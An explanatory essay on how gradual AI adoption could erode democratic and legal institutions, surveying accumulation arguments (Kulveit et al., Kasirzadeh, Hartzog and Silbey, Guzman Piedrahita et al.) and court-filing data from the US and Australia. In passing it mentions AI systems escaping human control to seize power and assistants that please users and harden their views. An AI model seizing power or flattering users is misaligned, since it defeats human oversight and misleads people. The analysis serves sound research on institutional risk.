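# How AI could gradually erode democratic and legal institutions

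## What it means for an institution to erode

Institutional erosion is the gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its job, often while its buildings, titles and procedures stay the same. Political scientists and constitutional lawyers know it mainly from countries where elected leaders weakened courts, legislatures and the press through small legal steps. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence could cause a similar loss, perhaps without anyone intending it. Public bodies adopt AI for ordinary reasons. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes governments with heavy debts, tight budgets and voters tired of red tape, to which cheaper and more consistent decisions naturally appeal. Each purchase may be sensible, but the worry is that many of them together could weaken the limits on power.

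Predictive and generative AI systems are both relevant to institutional erosion. A predictive system learns patterns from past records and uses them to score or label new cases, for example by estimating the probability that a defendant will miss a court date. A generative system, such as a large language model, produces new text, images or computer code in response to an instruction. A predictive system usually does one narrow job, whereas a language model can summarise the file, draft the decision and write the reasons for it, across many kinds of case.

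Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, state the worry most bluntly. *How AI Destroys Institutions* argues that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and that they will probably destroy civic institutions such as the rule of law, higher education and the free press. To assess this sweeping claim, or any milder version of it, we need to know what an institution is and what would count as losing one.

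### Institutions and what they are for

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations. An organisation is a group of people, with a budget and an address, that puts an institution into practice. The judiciary, for example, is an institution, and a town's district court is one of the organisations that put it into practice. Hartzog and Silbey make much the same distinction, saying that organisations make up institutions and that institutions exist through the everyday dealings of the people inside them. A judiciary can fail while every courthouse stays open, and a government can close a courthouse without harming the judiciary if the cases go elsewhere.

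Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* gives several reasons why written rules are only part of an institution. No rule is precise enough to cover every case that will arise. People other than the drafters have to apply and enforce the rules. Rules also rest on unwritten shared understandings. If those understandings change, the institution changes even though the text stays the same.

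The discussion below is mainly about courts, elections and the separation of powers. Courts settle disputes under rules known beforehand, and they let a person challenge an act of the state before a judge who does not answer to the official responsible. Elections let citizens replace those who govern them. In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg (2018) say that an election's result must be uncertain in advance and binding afterwards, and that the election must be repeatable. They use the political scientist Adam Przeworski's description of democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". The separation of powers gives the work of making, carrying out and judging the law to different bodies, so that each has checks on the others, meaning powers or practices it can use to stop, correct or punish their misuse of power.

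These institutions depend on one another. Huq and Ginsburg point out that an election needs officials who apply the same rules across a territory and courts that can settle disputes about the count. It also needs rights of speech and association, without which the opposition cannot organise. Damage to one institution can therefore spread to others whose own rules have not changed.

### Backsliding by lawful steps

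Political scientists call the political version of this process democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines it as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. This definition includes military coups, so Bermeo distinguishes several kinds of backsliding. The most relevant here is executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his own office one at a time. Because he does this by parliamentary vote, referendum or decree, he can present each step as the will of the voters. Cruder methods, such as suspending the constitution outright, have become rarer. Bermeo counts five elected leaders who did this during the 1990s, and only one case in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

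Huq and Ginsburg call their variant constitutional retrogression, which they define as a slow but ultimately substantial decay in competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. Any single step may look harmless or even be well justified, but the steps combine to cause damage. They require all three to decline together, which keeps the concept from covering every large constitutional change. They test it on the New Deal, the expansion of the American federal government in the 1930s. President Roosevelt broke the informal two-term limit, and they count his attempt to pack the Supreme Court as a low point for the rule of law. They still conclude that the New Deal was not retrogression, because elections stayed competitive and speech rights did not shrink.

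The third term, autocratic legalism, centres on the law itself. The political scientist Javier Corrales used it first, according to de Sa e Silva, and the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele developed it. Her *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) applies it to leaders who combine an electoral mandate with constitutional and legal change to free themselves from constraint. Because every step is legally valid, observers who look only for illegality find nothing wrong.

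Scheppele's main case is Hungary after 2010, where one measure shows how the method works. In 2011 parliament lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, effective from January 2012. The official aims were to align retirement ages across the public service and make room for younger lawyers. But senior judges held the leading posts, and Scheppele reports that the forced retirements opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Court accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the measure was not a suitable way to achieve either. Hungary was raising the general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years, but it took eight years of service from judges almost overnight. Filling so many posts in 2012 would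 also leave very few for young lawyers in 2013. The Court therefore found unjustified age discrimination. It did not base its ruling on the measure's effect on judicial independence, although that effect was why the measure mattered.

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) lists incremental abuses among the causes of backsliding because they divide and disorient the opposition. A change to judges' retirement age, for example, is hard to rally people against.

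These accounts fit the AI case imperfectly, because they mostly describe leaders who want more power. Bermeo's definition is explicitly about the state's own actions, and Scheppele writes of deliberate hijacking. An agency that buys software to clear a backlog fits neither description. "Erosion" suits that case better, because it means a loss of function from any cause, intended or not. But innocent changes can also enable deliberate abuse later. Peterson is concerned with automated procedures that well-meaning administrators build and that a later government with other aims inherits.

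### Four forms of gradual change

If institutions can be damaged without anyone intending it, it helps to describe gradual changes without starting from motives. Mahoney and Thelen classify them by what happens to the rules. The AI examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical, and the last is adapted from a scenario of Peterson's.

| Form | What happens | Mahoney and Thelen's example | AI illustration |
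| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones, quickly or slowly | Market institutions overtake state-run ones in China and Cuba | A statute ends hearings on benefit claims and lets software decide them |
| Layering | New rules go on top of old ones or beside them | A voucher option joins a system of neighbourhood schools | Caseworkers keep their powers but see a risk score before they decide |
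| Drift | The rules stay put while the world around them changes | Electoral districts keep their boundaries as voters move to the cities | A complaints office keeps its procedure while language models multiply the letters it receives |
| Conversion | The rules stay put and people turn them to a new purpose | The YMCA moves from a religious mission to community work | A new government turns an agency's automated review system against its opponents |

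In their account, the likely form of change depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can block it and how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. Where defenders have strong vetoes, open replacement is hard, so change tends to come by layering if discretion is narrow and by drift if it is wide. Where vetoes are weak, narrow discretion favours displacement and wide discretion favours conversion.

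Constitutions usually give courts fairly strong protection, so if Mahoney and Thelen are right, AI should affect courts mostly through additions to existing procedure or through outside pressure that the procedure fails to meet, and only rarely through a law that replaces judges. The first two kinds of change are easy to miss because nobody repeals anything. Mahoney and Thelen also observe that small additions can accumulate into a large change. The accumulation argument (that many AI deployments, each defensible alone, can together disable an institution) depends on this possibility.

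Gradual change is not necessarily bad. Mahoney and Thelen open with the British House of Lords, an assembly of hereditary aristocrats that survived into the democratic age because successive governments reformed it. Those governments trimmed its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most hereditary members around 2000, and few supporters of democracy would call these reforms erosion.

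### Telling erosion from reform

Neither the form of a change nor its legality shows whether it damages or improves an institution. Scheppele describes how the governments of Turkey and Hungary each enlarged the constitutional court while widening its jurisdiction so that it would receive many more cases. Critics could not tell from the statutes whether the extra judges were there to pack the court or to help it handle the added cases.

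A better test looks at what people can still do once the change is in place:

- Can those affected by a decision still contest it before someone with the power to alter it?
- Can citizens, or the body responsible, still remove the people who hold office?
- Can a later government still undo the change, given the staff, skills and legal powers that this would take?

If people can still do all this about as well as before, the change is a reform, good or bad. If the change has taken away or badly reduced any of these abilities, the institution has eroded, even if the procedure was lawful. The comparison is with what people could do in practice before the change, not with an ideal. A court that was slow and expensive before a reform and remains equally so afterward has not eroded.

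This sets a lower bar than Huq and Ginsburg do, because they judge whole political systems and the test applies to one institution at a time. A country can have a badly eroded system of benefit appeals and remain a democracy. The test also leaves borderline cases and gives no number for how much loss is too much, though indices of democracy attempt that for whole countries. Huq and Ginsburg face the same difficulty and accept it, since the word "heap" is useful even though nobody can say how many grains make one.

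Constitutions deliberately make some things hard to undo. Scheppele defends this practice, arguing that the rules of the political game should lie outside ordinary politics. A bill of rights that only a large majority can amend is hard to undo, but it protects people's ability to contest decisions, and the process for amending it is known and open. A change is troubling when it can no longer be undone because no one is left who can do the work, or no one has the authority to order it.

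When a court moves its hearings online, the change is reform if parties can still give evidence, object and appeal, the rules for appointing and disciplining judges stay the same, and the court can go back to its courtrooms next year. It is erosion if people without a reliable connection in practice lose their chance to be heard, because they are less able to contest decisions, even if the average litigant is better off. It is also erosion if the ministry sells the courtrooms and dismisses the clerks, because going back may then be too expensive for anyone to attempt.

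A court can also erode without any change in the rules, if the government ignores its rulings. The judges still hear cases and publish judgments, but contestability has collapsed, because a person can win her case and nothing happens. *The Contemporary Crisis of Constitutional Democracy* (Loughlin, 2019) describes whole regimes in this condition, which keep the formal trappings of constitutional democracy and flout its norms. Citizens may still be able to vote the government out, unless the rulings it ignores concern elections. Reversal would require no repeal, and ministers could start to comply tomorrow, but a later government would still have to rebuild, through its own conduct, the shared expectation of obedience on which the court's authority rested.

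The Hungarian retirement law falls between these two. *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory* reports the Hungarian Government's account that the country's own Constitutional Court had annulled the provisions in July 2012, with effect back to January, some months before the EU court in Luxembourg ruled. The Constitutional Court could still act because, by Scheppele's dating, it was not fully captured until about three years after the 2010 election. Judges could therefore contest the rule successfully, and it proved reversible. Its consequences were harder to reverse, because annulling a retirement age does not by itself return a court president to his post, and the European Commission (2012) spoke of hundreds of judges and prosecutors forced out during that year.

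### Coups, takeovers and harm to one person

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to oust the sitting executive. It is publicly recognizable and can be dated, as when the Thai army suspended the constitution in May 2014. Huq and Ginsburg call such rapid and near-complete collapses authoritarian reversion. They cite a 2011 study by Gero Erdmann in which only five of 52 episodes of backsliding over thirty years were full transitions from democracy to authoritarian rule. Slow erosion more often ends in a hybrid of democracy and authoritarianism. It can go further, as in Russia and Venezuela, where Scheppele estimates that a little over a decade passed between the first legal changes and the end of any democratic pretence.

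Unlike a sudden takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power for themselves, slow erosion can happen while the systems do what their operators ask and a human remains formally in charge of every decision. Tests of whether a model obeys instructions would therefore miss most of the problem, because the damage is to the institution around the model.

Harm to an individual is also distinct from institutional erosion. Suppose an automated system wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit. She may lose her home, which is serious even if no institution has eroded. But if she can appeal to an official who reads the file and restores the payment, the institution still works. It has eroded when people in her position can no longer get such mistakes corrected on appeal, perhaps because the official has lost the authority to overrule the system, or because he faces so many appeals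 that he approves its output without reading it. An agency can also lose the ability to correct mistakes years before one is serious enough to expose the loss.

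## How many small uses of AI could add up to institutional failure

An institution can erode even when nobody involved has made an indefensible decision. The accumulation argument tries to explain how. Several groups of researchers have put forward versions of it since 2024, with different vocabularies and very different endings, but they rely on much the same four premises:

1. Institutions restrain power partly through unwritten features, such as the effort a procedure takes, the delay before a decision, the trained judgement of staff and the need for many people to cooperate.
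2. Public bodies and citizens adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and in doing so they weaken these features.
3. Each deployment passes its own test, while nobody answers for the sum.
4. The same changes weaken the bodies that would otherwise notice the loss and correct it.

If all four premises are true, an institution can stop restraining power even though no one had a clear reason to block any single step. The outcome depends most on the premise that those who would correct mistakes have been weakened. Without it, the argument describes an ordinary policy mistake, which judges, journalists or voters eventually discover and repair.

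### Four versions of the argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw the most drastic conclusion. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought. In their view, both kinds of influence shrink if AI takes over the work. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI system that seeks power, because firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that do not.

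In the milder outcome, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but have less and less say over what happens. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy where they are no longer of much use. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might end in human extinction. They believe intervention is still possible but know of no concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

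Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a path to catastrophe, but hers ends in a visible event. She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken connected systems, including democratic institutions, markets and social trust, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger can be a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed. Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative hypothesis is a serious possibility that others have neglected, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

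Hartzog and Silbey make a narrower prediction, about civic institutions rather than the survival of humanity, but a bolder causal claim. In the abstract of the published article (77 UC Law Journal 727), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* summarises their view that AI does most of this damage while working exactly as intended. They therefore reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool that bad people might misuse.

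The most modest version is also the most detailed. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, model government as a loop with three stages. Citizens send in demands and information by voting, suing, commenting or protesting (input). Institutions weigh these and decide (processing). They then publish decisions and reasons that people can understand, contest and use when they next take part (feedback). The loop works only if the stages stay connected, so that what citizens send in affects what officials decide. AI can damage it in seven ways:

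- Belief homogenisation: many people rely on a few similarly trained models, so public debate draws on a narrower range of arguments.
- Belief reinforcement: assistants that remember their users and aim to please them harden the views those users already hold.
- Congested bureaucracy: cheap submissions exceed what an agency's staff can read.
- Epistemic flood: plausible content costs less to produce than to check, so corrections come too late.
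- Unauditable authority: automated decisions are too numerous to review, and nobody can verify the reasons given for them.
- Normative centralisation: a government that buys a model also imports the values its developer built into it.
- Power concentration: institutions come to need citizens less and AI suppliers more.

Alignment, the work of making AI models act as people intend, would solve only part of this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that congestion, epistemic flood and power concentration would persist however well models were aligned, because they result from cost and scale. Homogenisation, reinforcement and normative centralisation are partly side effects of alignment. For example, training a model to satisfy its users also trains it to agree with them. Alignment could partly address unauditable authority, since faithful explanations of model outputs would help, but officials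 would still face millions of decisions and legal barriers to inspection.

The draft's claim that all seven are already visible "to varying degrees" is vague. Cases of people swamping public offices with requests have been documented, but the argument about power concentration depends heavily on an analogy with states that live off oil revenue.

A reader can accept this modest version and reject the other three. Someone who doubts that AI will ever replace most human work should doubt the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a language model that writes passable letters is already enough to congest an office. Someone who thinks good design could make AI harmless to institutions disagrees with Hartzog and Silbey, but might still agree that current purchasing habits do harm. The modest version is worrying enough for courts, elections and government agencies, and it is the easiest of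 the four to check.

### Restraints that nobody wrote down

Official checks on power, such as judicial review or a parliamentary vote, also depend on inconvenience that is rarely written into statutes. An appeal takes an evening to write, which keeps the number of appeals close to what officials can read. Slow procedures give opponents time to organise and officials time to reconsider. An experienced clerk can notice that a file looks wrong even when no rule describes the problem. Carrying out an unlawful order takes many people, any of whom may refuse.

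Nobody designed these restraints, so there is no one responsible for replacing them when they disappear. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a public consultation that verifies every participant's identity to prevent fake comments. Officials have treated a long, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its author cares about the issue and knows something about it. Once everyone writes with AI help, length and polish no longer indicate care or knowledge. The agency then misreads what the public wants, even though every comment is genuine and lawful.

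Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that such accounts idealize the institutions they describe. *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, a post about the debate on the blog Indisputably, reproduces the abstract of his January 2026 response to Hartzog and Silbey. Perlman asks "relative to what?" because Hartzog and Silbey say that AI destroys institutions but never quite state the comparison. He thinks they are implicitly comparing institutions that use AI with ideal ones, in which courts guarantee accountability and universities pursue free inquiry, although real courts and universities often don't.

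This point applies most strongly to people whom the existing system fails. In an April 2026 assessment of both papers in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz quotes Perlman on people who cannot get legal help. For them, the alternative to flawed advice from a chatbot is usually no advice, rather than a competent lawyer. Requiring effort also favours people with time, education and money rather than people with good claims. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that channels for public participation have long favoured organised and wealthy groups.

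Horwitz cautions readers of Perlman's response that law school deans have reasons to be enthusiastic about AI, and that Perlman disclosed using the language model Claude to help draft the text. Neither point is evidence for or against Perlman's argument, much of which seems right. The accumulation argument should compare an institution with its own earlier practice, as the test for erosion does. That comparison will show that some restraints mostly kept deserving people out, so losing them would be an improvement, while others kept officials honest. Hartzog and Silbey have not separated the two kinds, so their argument supports a general suspicion of AI in institutions better than it supports the conclusion that AI will destroy them.

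They might answer that there is no time to sort. Horwitz suggests reading the dispute as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and a precautionary principle, which justifies acting against a sufficiently catastrophic and irreversible threat before all the costs and benefits have been counted. But the precautionary principle applies only if the damage would be irreversible, which depends on whether courts, legislatures and voters would lose the power to correct it. Showing that institutions are valuable does not answer that question.

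### What ordinary adoption does to them

Software is cheaper and more consistent than human staff and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, can work around the clock. Any harm from adopting it comes from what institutions give up to get these savings.

Hartzog and Silbey describe three things institutions lose by using AI. Staff who hand skilled work to AI lose the skill, or never acquire it, and spend their time fixing the AI's mistakes instead. Automating a decision removes the moments of reflection and conflict when someone might have objected, which institutions need in order to change course. Finally, AI replaces dealings between colleagues, and people who rarely work through a disagreement with another person become less able to see the purpose of an institution's roles and rules, or less willing to accept them.

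Skills may even disappear before AI can do the work, if people expect a task to be automated and stop training for it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A tribunal that expects software to draft its judgments within five years has little reason to teach anyone to draft them now. If the software then drafts poorly, the tribunal will lack trained people to do it instead.

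One common objection is that AI is a normal technology, which institutions will absorb as they absorbed earlier ones. Horwitz raises it with the example of newspapers, which generally benefited from replacing typewriters and Linotype typesetting machines with computers, although typesetters fared worse and their strike against the change helped put four newspapers out of business. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to decide how to use the results. A calculator's user has to know which calculation to do, while AI systems can increasingly choose the calculation as well as do it.

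This reply is partly a forecast, and the objection is stronger against some versions of the argument than others. If AI spreads slowly and people keep making most decisions themselves, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe becomes much less likely. A slow spread would weaken Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' argument less, because they say their mechanisms do not depend on full automation, but it would still give agencies time to adapt.

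A second criticism is that AI can also improve institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan used AI in 2024 to help respond to fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. The organisers randomly selected 447 citizens and put them in 44 online discussion rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The assembly wanted unsigned advertisements to be labelled and platforms to be liable for unsolicited deepfakes, and the resulting law passed with support from several parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues that tested a language model as a mediator. Across thousands of participants, people preferred the model's summaries of their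 group's position to those written by human mediators.

These cases are strong evidence against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI harms institutions simply by being used as designed, because in Taiwan the software worked as intended and citizens gained influence. The cases are less useful against the weaker premise about why institutions usually adopt AI. The Taiwanese organisers wanted to improve deliberation and used the software for one task in a process built around people. An agency that buys a system to clear its backlog has different priorities and may remove the conversations that the assembly was created to provide.

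### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Small harms often do not add up to a large one. Ten slightly annoying forms, for example, do not make a government tyrannical. The premise that nobody is responsible for the combined effect of many AI tools therefore needs a reason why testing each tool separately would miss a large combined effect. One reason is that different tools can make the same errors.

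Suppose a benefits agency sometimes drafts wrongful refusals. A caseworker checks each draft and misses 10% of the errors. Assume every applicant who receives a wrongful refusal appeals. A different official hears the appeals and also misses 10% of the errors. If the two people's mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the errors get past both checks (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).

Now the agency gives the caseworker an AI tool that summarises files, and trials show that her miss rate falls to 8%. A separate trial with the appeals official finds the same improvement. Both purchases look like successes. But both people now read the same summary, and if it omits a crucial fact, both are likely to miss the same error. The share of errors that survives is the caseworker's 8% multiplied by the chance that the official repeats her mistake:

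- If their mistakes remain unrelated, 0.64% of errors survive, and the agency has improved.
- If he repeats one in eight of her mistakes, 1% survive, the same as before.
- If he repeats all of them, 8% survive, eight times as many as before.

The numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic. Appeals are useful because a second person looks at the case afresh, and neither trial measured whether that person still did so. Each tool made its user more accurate but could still have made the appeal nearly worthless. The risk grows when public bodies buy from the same few suppliers, which is one reason Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want governments to use several providers.

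The premise does not always hold. In the same calculation, the agency ends up better off if the errors are unrelated, so benefits can accumulate too, as Perlman's demand for a fair comparison suggests. It is also still possible to test the whole process when AI is used. An auditor could insert known errors into the agency's files and count how many remain after the appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, using simulated citizens to find the point at which a consultation or regulatory process breaks down.

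They also find that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, mainly address particular high-risk uses and offer few tools for assessing combined effects. Critch and Russell, whom they cite, had earlier treated such effects as a separate class of risk because many independent deployments cause them and no single actor is mainly responsible. The gap in oversight that the premise describes therefore seems real today, though of the four premises this is probably the easiest for a government to make false.

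### Whether anyone would still correct the loss

Democracies recover from most of their mistakes because courts strike down rules, newspapers expose scandals and voters change governments. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state might correct one another in the same way, and give three reasons to doubt it.

Influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Helping one system can also shift the problem to another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on it just as it needs their taxes less. And the same incentives to replace people with machines operate everywhere, so an institution that still works well may not do so for long enough to help a failing one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add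 that the institutions at risk include those that would have to regulate AI.

Jedlička's main criticism is that scenarios like this leave out resistance. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only feedback that makes things worse, and so describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, trends can stall or reverse because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and counter-movements, and sometimes reject a technology because others are pressing it on them.

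Jedlička's charge is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and who propose countermeasures such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. But he is right that their answer explains how correction could fail, not how often it would. They expect companies and states to work around limits that cost them money, which is plausible, but costly limits on other industries have sometimes lasted. Jedlička does not claim that resistance makes the future safe. His own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict. He describes a wider range of possible outcomes but does not estimate how likely each one is.

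Research on democratic backsliding raises another objection, since elected leaders usually cause it. Hungary's Constitutional Court, for example, lost its independence for political reasons. If institutions that correct mistakes usually fail because someone disables them, then an argument about software may focus on the wrong cause.

Horwitz sees a similar weakness inside institutions that politicians do not control. In 2020, staff at the *New York Times* protested against its opinion editor, James Bennet. Horwitz argues that Bennet should have told the reporters that the opinion pages were none of their business, and that the publisher should have backed him. Instead, the publisher agreed to their demand that Bennet attend all-staff meetings, and later fired him. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped believing in institutional roles well before generative AI arrived, and suggests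 that AI may speed up this decline rather than start it.

If that is right, the accumulation argument needs only a smaller claim about correctors such as the courts. AI could make abuse easier for a leader who already wants to disable them, or leave them slower and less expert when he tries, without disabling them itself. Peterson's concern about automated procedures that pass to a later government fits this claim well. But if the argument rests on the smaller claim, limits on AI could achieve less, because a country with an ambitious autocrat would still be in danger without AI.

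### Observations that would count against each premise

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of political decline, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and how much ordinary democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They admit that there is often no outside standard for judging the results. More precise tests are possible for single institutions.

Evidence from before AI could undermine the idea that effort and delay restrain power. Some offices made filing free and easy years ago. If they still correct as large a share of wrongful decisions as they did before that change, the effort of filing provided very little protection. Trained judgement also provides little protection if experienced reviewers catch no more planted errors than beginners with a checklist.

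Researchers could test whether ordinary adoption weakens these restraints by comparing offices that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. The most useful measure would be how well staff perform with the system switched off. If staff in the early-adopting offices can still find mistakes, draft sound reasons and overrule the software when it is wrong, they have kept their judgement. Showing that they work faster with the system on would not answer the question, since nobody disputes that.

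The claim that small uses of AI add up to harm no one is responsible for would be wrong for any process where an end-to-end audit, like the benefits agency audit that used planted errors, found no more uncaught mistakes than before the AI tools were introduced. It would also be wrong wherever a specific body has a duty to measure the combined effects and a record of stopping deployments because of them.

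If courts, legislatures or voters steadily reversed harmful systems, and took no longer to remedy harm as AI spread, that would be evidence against the claim that they are becoming less able to correct it. One famous reversal would not be enough, because the claim is about a trend. A fall in complaints would not be enough either, since it could mean that an agency is making fewer mistakes or that people have learned that complaining is useless. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask people who did not complain.

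## Courts, cheap filings and machine-drafted judgments

People who cannot afford a lawyer use chatbots to write their claims, and some judges and their staff use similar tools for research and drafting. Critics fear that filings will overwhelm the courts, that invented material will end up in rulings, and that software will gradually take over judging. There is much better evidence about what is being filed than about how AI affects judges' decisions.

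### Why a small rise in filings can mean a long wait

The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly cheap submissions can cause congestion in a court:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Arrivals are the average number of new cases per day. Capacity is the number the court could decide per day if it always had a case to work on. Time in system runs from filing to decision.

Suppose a court can decide 100 cases a day and receives 90. A case then takes 1/(100 − 90) = 0.1 days on average. If filings rise to 98 a day, it takes 1/(100 − 98) = 0.5 days. A 9% increase in filings has made the delay five times as long. At 100 filings a day, the backlog grows without limit.

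People wait even when a court has spare capacity, because cases arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. Judges who run out of work on a quiet morning cannot save the unused hours for a busy afternoon. A court with two spare slots a day takes much longer to clear a clump than a court with ten. The formula assumes a single queue with random arrivals and case lengths, but real cases last months because the parties need time to respond. Still, in most queues, delay depends on the capacity left over, which a modest rise in filings can use up.

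A court can also prevent longer delays by spending less time on each case. The last column shows how much the same judges would have to cut the time per case to keep the delay at 0.1 days.

| Filings per day | Delay if judges work as before | Cut in time per case that keeps the delay at 0.1 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.1 days | none |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 4.8% |
| 98 | 0.5 days | 7.4% |
| 99 | 1 day | 8.3% |

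A court that takes this route looks healthy in any statistics on delay, even though its judges are reading less carefully.

### More people suing without a lawyer

The best records come from the US federal courts, where anyone may sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined about 4.6 million civil cases since 2005, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share with a self-represented party stayed at around 11% for almost two decades, then reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that count starts with the federal fiscal year in October, the full-year pace is roughly 44,000 to 50,000.

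Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs, while self-represented defendants have become slightly rarer. This makes sense if AI has made it easier to start a case, because defendants don't choose to be sued. The increase is concentrated in areas where people often sued without a lawyer before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with almost none in patent and securities cases.

It is hard to prove that AI caused the rise, because ChatGPT became available everywhere at once and left no unaffected courts to compare. Shah and Levy do not claim that it did. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to a causal test by using prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts as a comparison group. By fiscal 2025, self-representation outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to those petitions, or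 5.7 after an adjustment for the earlier trend. The comparison is limited because most prisoners already filed without lawyers, so their share had little room to rise whatever the cause. Zhang, Esposito and Yang also work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though their court figures do not depend on those tests.

The text of the complaints gives more direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of these complaints, so the flagged share may well be higher among complaints filed by people without lawyers. AI probably explains a large part of the rise in filings, but nobody can yet say how large.

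So far, the extra cases have not visibly slowed the federal courts. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic. But the courts have much more to read. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry records an event in the case, such as a motion, a response or an order. There are more cases, and each now averages 23.3 entries, up from 16.9. Lawyers are contributing too, with entries in cases with representation rising from 18.2 to 22.5.

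The courts are therefore handling much more material at about the same speed with roughly the same number of judges. They may have had spare capacity, clerks may have absorbed the extra work, or judges may be giving each document less attention, as in the last column of the table. Shah and Levy's data cannot separate these explanations, so the loss of attention is an inference. A court could check it by recording how long its judges and clerks spend on each file.

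### A tribunal close to its limit

Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for workplace disputes, is in more obvious trouble. Information Age reports that it handled about 30,000 matters in a typical year until 2023. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) counts 44,039 applications in the first ten months of the 2025–26 financial year, only 36 fewer than in all of the previous year, which had set a record. The statement calls the situation unsustainable.

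The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, says AI is the main cause. In a speech described in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he called its growing use by potential litigants "the only reasonable inference" and said he first noticed it in the wording of the applications. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission must also cut about 11% from its budget, so in the queue formula, arrivals are rising while capacity may be falling. The Commission also had to decide about 1,400 disputes over its own jurisdiction because of a Federal Court ruling unrelated to AI.

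The overloaded Commission is changing how it works. Staff are trying to settle some dismissal disputes informally, aiming to contact the parties within 14 days. The Commission is building an AI assistant to check workplace agreements before a member decides on them, and it is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. It will replace the paper forms for dismissal claims with an online portal, with exceptions for people who need them. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that parties must also disclose and check their use of AI from 20 October 2026.

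These are sensible responses, and members of the Commission will still make the decisions. But the Commission also hopes to save money through staff departures and smaller premises in Melbourne, where its lease ends in December 2027. The Commission says specialised hearing rooms are hard to find on the ordinary property market. Moving to smaller premises could therefore make the shift to online hearings hard to reverse, as when a court sells its courtrooms, though no one has yet shown that it has caused harm.

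### Access to drafting and access to justice

Much of the new litigation may be an improvement, since the effort of filing also kept out people with good claims. In Vermont, according to The Decoder, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make a federal agency process their long-delayed applications. Online guides told them to draft the complaint with Microsoft Copilot and file in Vermont because the court there was supposedly fast. This is a heavy load for a small court, but hearing such cases is part of a court's job, and the applicants could previously do little about the delays.

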